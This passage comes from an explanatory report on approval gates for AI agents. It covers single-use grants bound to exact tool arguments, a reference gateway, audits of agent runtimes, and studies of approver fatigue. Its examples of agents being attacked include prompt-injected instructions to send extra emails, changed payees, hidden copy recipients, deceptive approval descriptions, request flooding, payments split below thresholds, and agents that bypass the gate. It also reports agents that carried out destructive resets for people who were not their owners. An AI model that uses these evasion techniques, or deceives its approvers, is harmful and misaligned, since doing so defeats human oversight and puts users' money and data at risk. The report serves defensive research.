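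The rule does not require a particular technology. In the regulation's introductory text, the European Commission (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible methods. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the provider does not have to compute the code on the customer's device.

The amount and the payee are the main details of a payment, but many other actions have more details to check. An email can go to the right person with the wrong attachment, and an export can go to the right place with ten times too many records. A grant for an agent's action therefore has to cover every argument. Batch payments need this too, because the regulation ties the code for a batch only to the total amount and the listed payees. On that wording alone, the code might stay valid if 1,000 euros moved from one payee in the batch to another. If the grant were tied to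 the full list of payments, that change would make it invalid.

### From a proposed call to a used grant

*Approve What, Exactly?* describes a gateway called Agent Step-Up that applies the same idea to any tool call. The gateway runs on a separate computer from the agent and holds the credentials for the bank, the mail server and other services. The agent can only send requests to the gateway.

Suppose the invoice agent proposes the 4,800-euro transfer to the supplier's new account. The gateway first puts the call in a standard form, because an agent can write the same call in many ways, such as with the amount before or after the account number, or with an email address in capitals. Each tool has a fixed list of arguments and their types, and the gateway rejects any call with an argument that isn't on the list, since an extra field could change the effect. The standard form also includes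 the user, the session, the agent and the request's expiry time.

The gateway then computes a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same record:

*h* = SHA-256(record in standard form)

Changing 4,800 to 4,801 in the record produces an unrelated SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash. The gateway can therefore use the hash to represent the whole call.

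Next, the gateway stores the call and holds it. The agent receives only an identifier, which it can use later to ask for the result. The gateway writes the approval request itself, from the stored record, so the agent cannot describe one payment and submit another. Any explanation the agent has supplied appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.

If the approver agrees, their phone signs a second hash:

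*c* = SHA-256(purpose label, *h*, approval identifier, nonce, hash of any reusable grant)

A nonce is a random number that the gateway uses only once. The expiry time is part of the record, so *h* already covers it. The phone signs with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the device, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who has the public key can later confirm which call the phone signed.

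When the agent comes back with the identifier, the gateway changes the grant's status from "approved" to "consumed" and executes the stored call. The gateway has to check and change the status in one indivisible operation, because two requests may arrive at almost the same moment. If it used separate steps, both requests could find "approved" and the supplier would be paid twice, for a total of 9,600 euros. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Intent to Execution Grant* with a small implementation for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded.

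### Changed accounts, second uses and lost replies

If the agent returns with a different account number, the new hash does not match the stored one and the gateway refuses the call. The agent doesn't need to resend the arguments, because the gateway executes its own copy. A payment to the other account needs a new request and a new grant, even if the agent is only correcting a typo.

If the agent presents the grant a second time, the gateway finds that it has already been used and refuses. Wu and colleagues point out that a nonce alone does not prevent reuse. It distinguishes one grant from another, but the gateway still has to record which grants the agent has used. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that operate laboratory instruments, has the instrument keep a list of used nonces until the grants expire. The instrument can then delete them, because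 it would reject an expired grant anyway.

Expiry limits how long a decision can take effect. If the grant expires at 10:15 and the agent tries to use it at 10:16, the gateway has to request a new decision. But circumstances can change before then. The supplier might phone at 10:05 to say that the new account is not theirs. Wu and colleagues therefore allow an unused grant to be revoked, and their gate checks current conditions again at the moment of use. In their scheme, a grant starts as issued and ends permanently as consumed, expired or revoked. If the gate cannot tell which state a grant is in, it should refuse the action.

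A lost reply is harder to handle. Suppose the gateway sends the payment to the bank, but its connection to the agent fails before the agent receives the result. If the agent retries with the same identifier, the grant has already been consumed, so the gateway does not pay again and ideally returns the recorded result. But if the agent submits the payment as a new call, the gateway will ask for another grant. The approver then needs to see that an identical payment went out a few minutes earlier, or they may approve a duplicate.

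The gateway may have no record of the result either. It could crash after marking the grant as consumed but before the bank receives the order, or the bank could pay and its confirmation could get lost. If the gateway marks the grant first, the payment happens at most once but possibly not at all, whereas paying first could lead to a second payment after a crash. Wu and colleagues state that a consumed grant does not prove that the action took place. For actions that are hard to undo, it is usually safer to mark the grant first and then check the bank's records. If the service accepts a unique reference with each order and ignores repeats, as some do, the gateway can send the grant's identifier as the reference and retry safely.

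### What the reference gateway guarantees

*Approve What, Exactly?* sets seven requirements for an approval:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Independence | The agent cannot read, forge, answer, alter or reuse an approval |
| Effect binding | Only the action whose hash the approver signed can run |
| Single use | An approval has a nonce and an expiry time and leads to at most one execution |
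| Trusted display | The gate's own code writes the request, and different actions look different |
| Verifiable record | A third party can check that the approver's device signed this action |
| Limited scope | A reusable grant covers only the approved arguments, except for listed fields with fixed limits |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot obtain approval by sending many requests |

The researchers checked a model of the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that none exist for any number of sessions. In the model, a completely hostile agent chooses every call, sees everything the gateway returns and can send the gateway any message. Tamarin proved that the gateway executes each approval at most once, that the approver's device signed the exact action that runs, and that a reusable grant stays within its limits on amount and number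 of uses.

Single use holds without any of the three assumptions that the paper lists. The claim about the signature assumes only that nobody but the device's owner can register a user's first passkey. The claim that a person approved the action also assumes that the person decides from the gateway's information instead of the agent's explanation, and that the page shows the request accurately, since a passkey signs a value without displaying it. When the researchers dropped any one assumption, Tamarin found an attack on the claims that depended on it.

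They also removed parts of the design to see what each contributes. Removing the step that marks a grant as consumed broke only the single-use guarantee. Replacing the passkey with a shared secret key broke only the verifiable record, because anyone who can check a signature made with a shared key can also produce one. All 53 statements they tested, including those meant to fail, gave the expected result.

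The proof is about a model, so it does not rule out bugs in the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python. It also assumes that no two records share a hash, and it does not cover any free text that a reusable grant lets the agent change. That the approver reads the request remains an assumption.

The researchers then ran 27,108 scripted trials of the gateway and several simpler designs, with simulated approvers and mock accounts. In four scenarios, the agent tried to misuse an approval after it had been given, for example by changing the action or using the approval twice. All four attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole run or session, and never succeeded against the gateway. As with Leong's monitor, the zero success rate only shows that the code worked as designed.

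The gateway also completed all 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. Processing a call that needed approval took about 3.5 milliseconds and checking the passkey took 3.4, excluding network delays, so the main burden is the approver's time.

Approving on a separate phone made no measurable difference in these trials. A request displayed by trusted code on the agent's own computer did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because of reusable grants. However, none of the trials simulated an attacker who controlled that computer's display, which is the case the phone is meant for. The phone's signature also gives the operator a record that an auditor can check without trusting the gateway.

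### How current agent software handles approvals

In the same paper, the researchers audited ten agent runtimes, replacing the model with a fixed stand-in so that the results did not depend on a model's behaviour. They reviewed OpenClaw only from its released code. Another runtime, smolagents, had no built-in approval. Two others had two approval mechanisms each, which the researchers assessed separately.

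Effect binding was measurable for eight mechanisms. A mechanism passed if the approved action stayed the same both when someone resumed the run with different data and when someone edited the run's saved state. It got a partial result if it withstood only the resume with different data, and failed if another user or component could change the action through the runtime's documented functions.

| Approval mechanism | Effect binding | Single use |
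|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Partial |
| AutoGen, code approval | Pass | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Partial | Partial |
| LangGraph | Fail | Partial |
| Agno | Fail | Partial |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Partial |
| CrewAI, check before tool call | Fail (low severity) | Pass |

All five partial results for single use occur because the runtimes store the approval in the run's saved state. If someone restores an earlier copy, perhaps to recover from a crash, that copy still shows the approval as unused and the action runs again. A gate can prevent this by keeping its record of used grants where restoring the run won't change it. Wu and colleagues kept their grants in memory, so their trials with simultaneous requests provide little evidence about recovery after a restart.

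In Agno versions 3.0.9 and 3.0.10, repeating an approved call made it run twice. Version 3.1.3 ran the call only once but still allowed the action to be changed after approval, although an earlier report had listed 3.0.9 as the last affected version. Because an update can fix one problem and leave another, operators who rely on a runtime's approvals should test them again after each update.

The audit covers the approval functions as their developers document them, and a careful team could add the missing checks. It does not include Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor. The researchers have their own design to promote, but they also found that other systems bind approvals to actions well. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit rejected altered actions and accepted each approval only once, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol withstood every attack they ran on its binding.

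### Other forms of exact grant

For laboratory instruments, Zhu and colleagues make the required approval depend on the damage an operation could do. An operation that uses up an irreplaceable sample, costs a lot or is hard to reverse needs either a fresh token from a human operator or a standing policy grant. A hazardous operation, such as one involving high voltage or radiation, always needs a token signed by a safety authority, and the instrument must also report that its physical safety locks are in order. The token contains a hash of the instrument, the operation and its settings. The system converts all values to standard units before hashing, so a token for 500 volts matches a request for 0.5 kilovolts but not one for 600 volts.

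Zhu and colleagues have not implemented or tested this design. They also identify a weakness in any gate that uses risk classes. Each laboratory declares how dangerous its own operations are, and if it labels a hazardous operation as routine, the instrument never requires a token. They propose minimum risk classes for each type of instrument, which outsiders could check.

Wu and colleagues tie the grant to the reasons for the decision as well as the action. For example, a company might require proof of delivery before a payment. If the evidence is unknown, missing, expired or contradictory, their gate refuses. After approving an action, the system records the action, the version of the rules and the evidence, then issues the grant in a separate step. If the rules change between approval and grant, the system has to decide again. Their implementation passed 34 fixed test cases and 15 further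 checks, all of which they designed themselves.

*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) would tie the grant to even more details, including where the instruction came from and how many agents had passed the task along. A grant for a refund of 12.00 would not cover one of 1,200.00, and an agent using a web browser would lose its grant if it moved to another website. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is one inventor's proposal, not a standard, and it expires in February 2027.

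OAuth is a widely used framework that lets a user authorise one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password. Its ordinary permissions are broad, such as read access to a profile. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), a specification on the IETF's standards track, adds a field for exact details, such as a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant's account. The user agrees to these details, and the server that issues the permission enforces them together with the payment service.

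However, an exact description does not make a permission single-use. The token in the specification's example is valid for an hour and comes with a second token for renewing it, so the payment service has to record that the payment has already happened. The specification also lets each service determine whether a new request goes beyond an earlier one. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, a draft extension by Zehavi (2026), proposes standard error messages for requests that lack necessary details. These could tell an agent what to include when it asks for permission.

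### Permissions that outlive their use

A standing permission can be dangerous even if the agent has used it correctly so far. After the last payment of the day, the invoice agent can still transfer money until somebody withdraws the permission, and an instruction hidden in the next document could exploit that. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this risk by counting the permissions an agent has but does not need at each step *t* of a task:

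excess = Σₜ |*A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ|

Here *A*ₜ is the set of permissions available at that step and *P*ₜ the set the step requires. Suppose an agent has to read a file, change a setting and send a message. If it holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unneeded permissions at each step, or six in total. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission ends with its step, the total is zero. Granting permissions later therefore removes half of the excess, and the other half consists of permissions the agent has already used and no longer needs.

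In 12 constructed workflows, the average totals for these three methods were 26, 13 and 0. An agent with every permission in its field scored 117. These numbers follow from the definitions and the choice of workflows, so they illustrate the measure but are not evidence about real agents.

Yu and colleagues also tested a small model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated email task. In 12 of the 24 runs, a tool result that arrived after the approved email contained an instruction to send another one to an outside address. The model tried to do so every time. The second email went out in all nine of these runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three where permissions ended with each step. The agent completed the required steps in all 24 runs.

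The experiment used one task and one old model, and all three repetitions of each condition had the same outcome. The researchers also knew in advance which permission each step needed, which an operator usually would not. The short-lived permissions covered a tool for one step, not an exact call, so the agent could still have emailed the wrong person at the sending step. The experiment supports withdrawing permissions promptly, but it did not test grants tied to exact arguments.

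### When a reusable grant makes sense

Asking for a new grant every time can cause approval fatigue, for instance if the invoice agent has ten invoices from the same courier firm.

The payment regulation makes exceptions for similar reasons. A provider may let customers confirm a list of trusted payees once and then pay them without further checks. It may do the same for a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. Customers must confirm again if they change the list or the series. Providers may also skip the check for online payments of up to 30 euros, as long as the earlier payments since the last check total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five in a row.

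The gateway in *Approve What, Exactly?* has an "allow similar" option with comparable limits. The agent may vary the amount up to a maximum and change free text up to a fixed length, but the recipient, account, file path and web address stay fixed. The grant also has a maximum number of uses, a total limit and an expiry time, and it applies to one tool in one session. The approver signs these limits together with the first action. For the courier firm, a grant might allow ten payments of up to 500 euros each and 2,000 euros in total. The agent could overpay by at most 2,000 euros, all of it to the courier firm's account.

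A reusable grant covers many actions with one decision, so a careless decision does more damage. In one simulated attack, the agent tried to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient. Offering reusable grants reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero with a fairly attentive approver, but raised it from 30% to 70% with a careless one. These rates depend on assumptions about approvers' behaviour. The paper also provides no evidence that reusable grants save many requests, because none of the AgentDojo tasks repeated a similar action.

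For month-end payments to 60 suppliers, the operator could instead use one grant that covers an exact list. The approver signs the list once, and the gate makes each of the 60 payments once. The agent cannot change anything on the list, but the approver has to check 60 lines. A question submitted to the EBA raises a related difficulty for banks, whose customers' batches may contain thousands of account numbers.

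Reusable grants work best when the recipient is fixed and the operator could tolerate losing the full amount. They are a poor fit for a transfer to a new account, because the account is what the approver needs to check. For laboratory work, Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend standing grants with a defined scope for frequent operations that are costly or hard to reverse, and individual approval for rare, hazardous ones.

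### What a single-use grant cannot stop

A grant ensures that the action that runs is the one the approver signed. The gateway will still carry out a harmful action if the approver signs it, whether knowingly or because they were deceived. If the forged invoice fools both the agent and the person in accounts, the gateway will make a single payment of 4,800 euros to the fraudster and keep a valid signature for it.

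The exact arguments also do not always determine the effect. If a grant covers emailing "report.pdf" and someone changes the file after the approval, the call still matches the grant. The gate can prevent this by including the file's contents in the hash.

A grant also gives no protection if the agent can reach the bank another way. An agent whose web browser is logged in to the company's account can pay without going through the gate. Das requires every route to either enforce the check or be unable to produce the same effect. Wu and colleagues do not claim to guarantee this and leave it to each operator. The simplest solution is to let only the gate hold the bank credentials, as in the reference gateway. The operator can then compare the bank's records with the used grants. Any payment that required a grant but has none must have taken another route.

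Finally, an agent can do harm in steps that are each too small to trigger a signal. If the gate requires a grant only above 1,000 euros, five payments of 960 euros add up to 4,800 euros without requiring one. In the gateway's trials, splitting a payment this way always worked unless there was a limit on the combined amount, in which case it never did. By default, the gateway requires a new approval once a user's agents take more than five actions other than reads, or pay out more than 200 dollars, within ten minutes, and a reusable grant does not meet this requirement. But an agent that stayed just below 200 dollars every ten minutes could still pay out almost 28,800 dollars in a day, so the operator would also need a daily limit.

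## Who should give the grant, and do approvers notice danger?

If the person in accounts signs a grant for the forged invoice, the gate will allow the payment to the fraudster. The approver therefore has to notice when something is wrong with a request and have the authority to decide on it. Researchers have mostly studied whether approvers notice problems, and people do poorly at it.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

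In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, and published an experiment that compared human approval with its classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

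The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 commands, and both let 110 through. A gate that ran a command only if both the classifier and the tester allowed it would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. A gate that asked the tester to decide whenever the classifier flagged a command would have stopped only 137, because testers approved the other 800 flagged commands. This assumes that people answer a flagged request as they answer an ordinary prompt, which the experiment did not test because nothing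 marked the dangerous prompt as unusual.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a decision it was announcing. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts testers refused, so the experiment compares only how often they missed the dangerous ones. It also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If hasty testers got through 50 prompts sooner, part of the drop from 17% to 5% would reflect their haste rather than fatigue.

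These limits make the exact figures uncertain, but to match the classifier, developers protecting their own files would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

### Would people read rarer prompts more carefully?

If repetition caused the drop from 17% to 5%, requesting approval only when a signal fires should lead to better decisions than requesting it for every action. But testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls, the classifier sent the approver about 48 requests, about 8 of them harmful. An approver who refused 17% of the harmful requests would stop one or two, and one who refused 5% would usually stop none. Making requests rare may be necessary, but it is probably not enough.

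Approvers may notice danger more often in requests that follow a signal. The request can include the reason the signal fired, and if one request in six is harmful, approvers have more reason to look for danger. A browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* suggests that expecting danger may help. Across 40,000 plays, players missed about a third of the threats, compared with 86% in Anthropic's experiment. The commands were different, and players of such a game expect threats and have no other work to finish. But it seems people can recognise many dangerous commands when they are looking for them.

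No published experiment appears to test approval prompts that are rare and appear only when an operator's signal fires. The nearest is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user wanted. One group decided on every action. For another group, an automated review came first, but participants still had to decide on all seven overreaching actions. The first group approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions and the second approved 46.1%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the automated review made people more careful.

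A third group wrote four rules before the day began, and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them as prompts. Their rules determined which actions reached them, so the figure does not prove that writing rules made people careless. The experiment is also weak evidence about rare requests, because more than a third of the actions were harmful and the simulated day was too short for prompts to become routine, as they might over weeks.

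Requesting approval less often can also let more attacks through unreviewed. *Approve What, Exactly?* includes a simulation in which each prompt makes the approver more likely to accept the next one. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions with no approval requests, 35% when every action needed approval, and 31% when only amounts and new payees triggered a request. The simulated approver made fewer mistakes under this last rule, but attacks through actions that no longer needed approval accounted for 25 of the 31 percentage points, cancelling most of the benefit. The paper presents these figures as a test of its assumptions about fatigue, which no human data supports. They still illustrate that reducing requests is not enough if the gate doesn't cover the right actions.

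### Approvals in everyday work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August article, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because if one call in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect approver would still accept 99.9% of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than prompts. That is plausible, although people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and a single command within an accepted plan gives them less to disagree with.

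Users' settings are stronger evidence that they want to avoid prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, as did 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real work, but users had chosen their own mode. People who approve commands by hand may do different work, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the approval method.

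Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. The two groups overlap. Since people mainly report cases where something went wrong, the collection cannot show how often approvals fail.

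*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used code review records to track changes in 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents to public projects. The study divided their 11,429 reviews from 2025 into an early and a late period for each person. Between the two periods, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews contained comments without a verdict. Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience, the average number of comments on specific lines fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

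Reviewers whose approval rate rose tended to write fewer comments, which fits declining scrutiny. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over that period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during 2025, and better code would also deserve more approvals and fewer comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the researchers think this probably reflects a longer queue, not closer reading.

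Approving a code change also differs from answering a permission prompt. A reviewer can see the proposed change and return to it later, while a prompt interrupts other work and often shows only a command. The study supports the idea that scrutiny declines with experience, but its percentages do not apply to prompts.

### What developers say they do

Two surveys from late 2026 asked developers about their own habits but did not observe whether they stop dangerous actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the real share is higher, because people may not notice or admit the change.

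People said they looked more closely at riskier actions. About 77% said they paid more attention to writing, deletion and requests for greater privileges, and 64% to requests they did not expect. This is encouraging for a gate that requires approval only for privileged actions, but the answers describe intentions. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds would defeat the purpose of a faster tool.

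Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and compared how they reviewed an agent's code with how they approved its actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers were least likely to skip close review for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved these without it.

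Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show whether knowing about incidents makes people less careful, but it gives reason to doubt that training about incidents would be enough to make approvals reliable.

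Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky types of action without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that seeing the changed lines gives people something concrete to check.

About 65% of those developers also said they wanted the agent to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. *When Should Users Check?* (Salerno et al., 2025) reports that its 48 participants preferred confirmation during a task to the usual check at the end. These preferences make people more likely to accept being asked for approval, but do not show that they will catch harmful requests.

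### What the approver has to see

Even a careful approver cannot judge an effect that the request leaves out. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent proposes an ordinary build command. The prompt shows only that command, but the project contains a malicious component that copies the user's secret login key and changes their settings during the build. The browser game's creator noticed a similar problem with prompts to read a shell settings file. Some developers keep passwords for online services in that file, so the same command may be harmless on one computer and expose passwords on another.

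For file changes, the system can sometimes show the effect before it becomes permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of changed or deleted files instead of guessing the effect from the command. The system asks before letting the agent read a secret, because the user cannot undo that. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents that could see the effects of their commands undid the damage. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so the user had to catch them in the final review.

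Emails and payments take effect in other systems, so the request has to show what the call will do. For the invoice with the new bank account, the approver needs to see the amount, the supplier's name, and the old and new account numbers. They also need to see that the new number came from today's invoice, because that is why the gate stopped the payment. A message saying only "Pay the supplier's invoice?" leaves out the account change and the source of the new number.

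Sometimes an action's danger is visible only alongside earlier actions. An export may be permitted on its own but complete a leak that began with other permitted calls. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a display that links the pending action to earlier ones by their combined consequence, instead of listing them in chronological order.

An attacker who has hijacked an agent can also use it to write a reassuring approval request, which the user may trust more than a message from a stranger. *Are You Sure?* (2026) calls this agent-mediated deception and contrasts it with phishing, in which the attacker has to deceive the person directly. The reference gateway avoids this by writing the request itself from the stored call.

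### Fifteen models as approvers

*Approve What, Exactly?* measured how much this matters when language models are the approvers. The researchers gave 15 models from nine vendors 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled attacks. Depending on the condition, the model saw only the agent's description, the gateway's own request (called a card) with the agent's explanation, or the card alone. The models made 6,120 decisions in total.

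In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent added a hidden copy to an address the attacker controlled and described everything except the copy. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card.

The models caught 30% of all harmful requests with the description and 98% with the card. Individual models ranged from 13% to 52% with the description and from 90% to 100% with the card. When they saw only the agent's text, they caught none of the attacks with decoy recipients or forged descriptions, because the text contained no sign of the attack. With the card, they did worst on attacks that replaced a value with another plausible one, catching 88%. The approver still has to know what the action should do, because the card shows only what it will do.

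The models refused none of the harmless near misses when they saw the description, but 16% when they saw the card. Much of this came from the placeholder text that the researchers had used for the bodies of messages and files to avoid real content. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder as a reason, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders cannot explain the better detection, since models that saw the card would still have caught 92% of harmful requests if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss.

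The test was also small. The researchers wrote the requests themselves and selected the models automatically on a single day. The low score for descriptions partly reflects how they built the attacks, since some descriptions were identical for a harmful and a harmless request. The researchers stress that these are not results about people. Unlike a person, a model can read every line of a card in a few seconds without getting bored.

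It is also unclear whether the card should include the agent's explanation. Removing it changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. But in a simulation where the agent lied about the pending action, an approver who believed its text let 54% of attacks through, with or without the card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. Nobody knows how many people behave like that simulated approver, so the safer choice is to hide the explanation until the approver asks for it. The paper similarly recommends putting the explanation in a collapsed box.

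A card can also show too little. In another simulation, 20% of attacks got through when the card listed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% with a full card, because the shorter card left out details such as an email's extra recipient.

### The user, a second person or a model

The user who gave the agent its task is the usual approver. They know what they asked for and can often recognise at once that an action does not fit. But they want the task finished and may be busy with other work when the request arrives. They may also lack the authority to decide. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper prepared for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, describes an agent that helps a company take on a new employee. If the signing bonus exceeds the company's limit, the agent has to ask someone entitled to make an exception.

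The gate must also check that the answer comes from the right person. *Approve What, Exactly?* recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. In another case, someone changed their display name to the owner's, and the agent deleted its own files for them.

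A second person is useful when they can check something the first person has not. If the person in accounts phones the supplier, they learn whether the new account is genuine, which neither the agent nor the user can tell from the invoice. If they only see the same request and click "approve", they add little new information. A second person may also know less about the task and so need more context and time.

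No study described here compares approval by a second person with approval by the user. The nearest evidence comes from repeat reviewers of agent code, who also became more willing to approve. Yu, Jia and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person. Both precautions are sensible, but their study did not test them.

A separate model can answer quickly and does not become less careful after 50 requests. Given an accurate card, the models in the 15-model test caught far more than the people in Anthropic's experiment did, although the two tests used different requests. But a model's approval counts as permission only for actions the operator has agreed in advance to let it approve. If only the finance director may approve a payment, the model can only refuse the request or pass it on. An approval protocol from Microsoft likewise does not accept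 a model's output as human approval.

An operator can have a model refuse clearly harmful requests and a person decide on the rest. The counts from Anthropic's experiment suggest that this helps only if the person cannot approve requests the model has refused.

### Does a second device help?

Some companies already send approval requests to another device. IBM, with the identity company Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico, describes a system that lets routine actions proceed automatically and sends high-risk ones to an authorised person. The request might read "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", and for the most serious actions the person has to tap a physical key. The tap proves that someone with the key was present, but that person could still fail to recognise a fraudulent vendor, and IBM offers no evidence on how often approvers would notice.

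*Approve What, Exactly?* found no measurable benefit from approval on a phone, but none of its tests simulated an attacker who controlled the computer's display. Even where a phone defeats such an attacker, it does not make a person read the request more carefully. It could make things worse if the notification arrives during a meeting and the person taps it away, but no study here has measured this.

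The accuracy of what an approval device shows also depends on where the information comes from. IBM's system uses Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard for asking a person to approve something on a separate device. In CIBA, the system that makes the request also supplies the details, so if the agent can influence them, the person may see a false description even if the phone is secure.

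A second device also doesn't stop an agent from sending repeated requests until the person gives in. In a simulation, this attack always succeeded when the gateway set no limits. It still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with a limit on the number of requests and a lockout after three refusals. The simulated approver was imperfect by assumption, so real success rates could differ. But each request that reaches the approver gives the attacker another chance of a careless approval.

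### Agents that act faster than people can answer

One objection to asking a person for approval is that agents act too quickly. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to the campaigns that get the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of calls in a few seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. No person could judge each call, and anyone who tried would soon approve them by reflex. South concludes that for such agents, the operator has to set limits in advance, such as a maximum budget and a list of permitted campaigns, instead of approving each action.

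This objection is strong against a gate that requires approval for every privileged action, but much weaker against one that requires it only when a signal fires. The same paper proposes a gate of the second kind, which lets routine actions run and requires a person's approval on a separate channel for anomalous ones. In the advertising example, moving money between existing campaigns could proceed within the budget, while a transfer to a new recipient would wait. If the agent made 500 harmless calls and the signals had a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the analyst would receive about two unnecessary requests, and the other calls would run without waiting.

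Even a low false alarm rate can produce many approval requests when agents make many calls. South expects that one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. At 20,000 harmless calls a day, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would produce 80 unnecessary requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already answered 50 prompts in a session refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. With that many requests, the operator would have to restrict the signals to fewer kinds of action, share the requests among several approvers, or let the gate refuse some actions without asking anyone.

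## When should the gate block, and when should it only warn?

A gate can hold a flagged call for approval only if somebody has time to answer. For other flagged calls, the operator has to choose between refusing them and letting them run with a warning. Refusing them prevents harm but also stops legitimate work, while a warning prevents harm only if its recipient acts on it.

### What each response assumes about its recipient

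A warning can help an agent that is still working for the user but lacks information, for example that a web page it has just read contains suspicious instructions. A hijacked agent may ignore the warning, and an overeager one may find a reason why it does not apply.

A warning to a person is useful only if they see it in time to act. If the invoice agent has already sent the 4,800 euros when the company is warned that the account is new, the company can only phone its bank. A warning given in advance, such as a label on a setting, can describe the risk only in general terms, because nobody knows yet which call will go wrong.

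Holding a call for a grant works only if an approver answers while the action is still useful, has the authority to decide, and can recognise a bad request, which most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to do. Refusing a call doesn't need anyone's attention, but the signal must be right often enough, and stopping must be safer than continuing, which is not always true halfway through a task.

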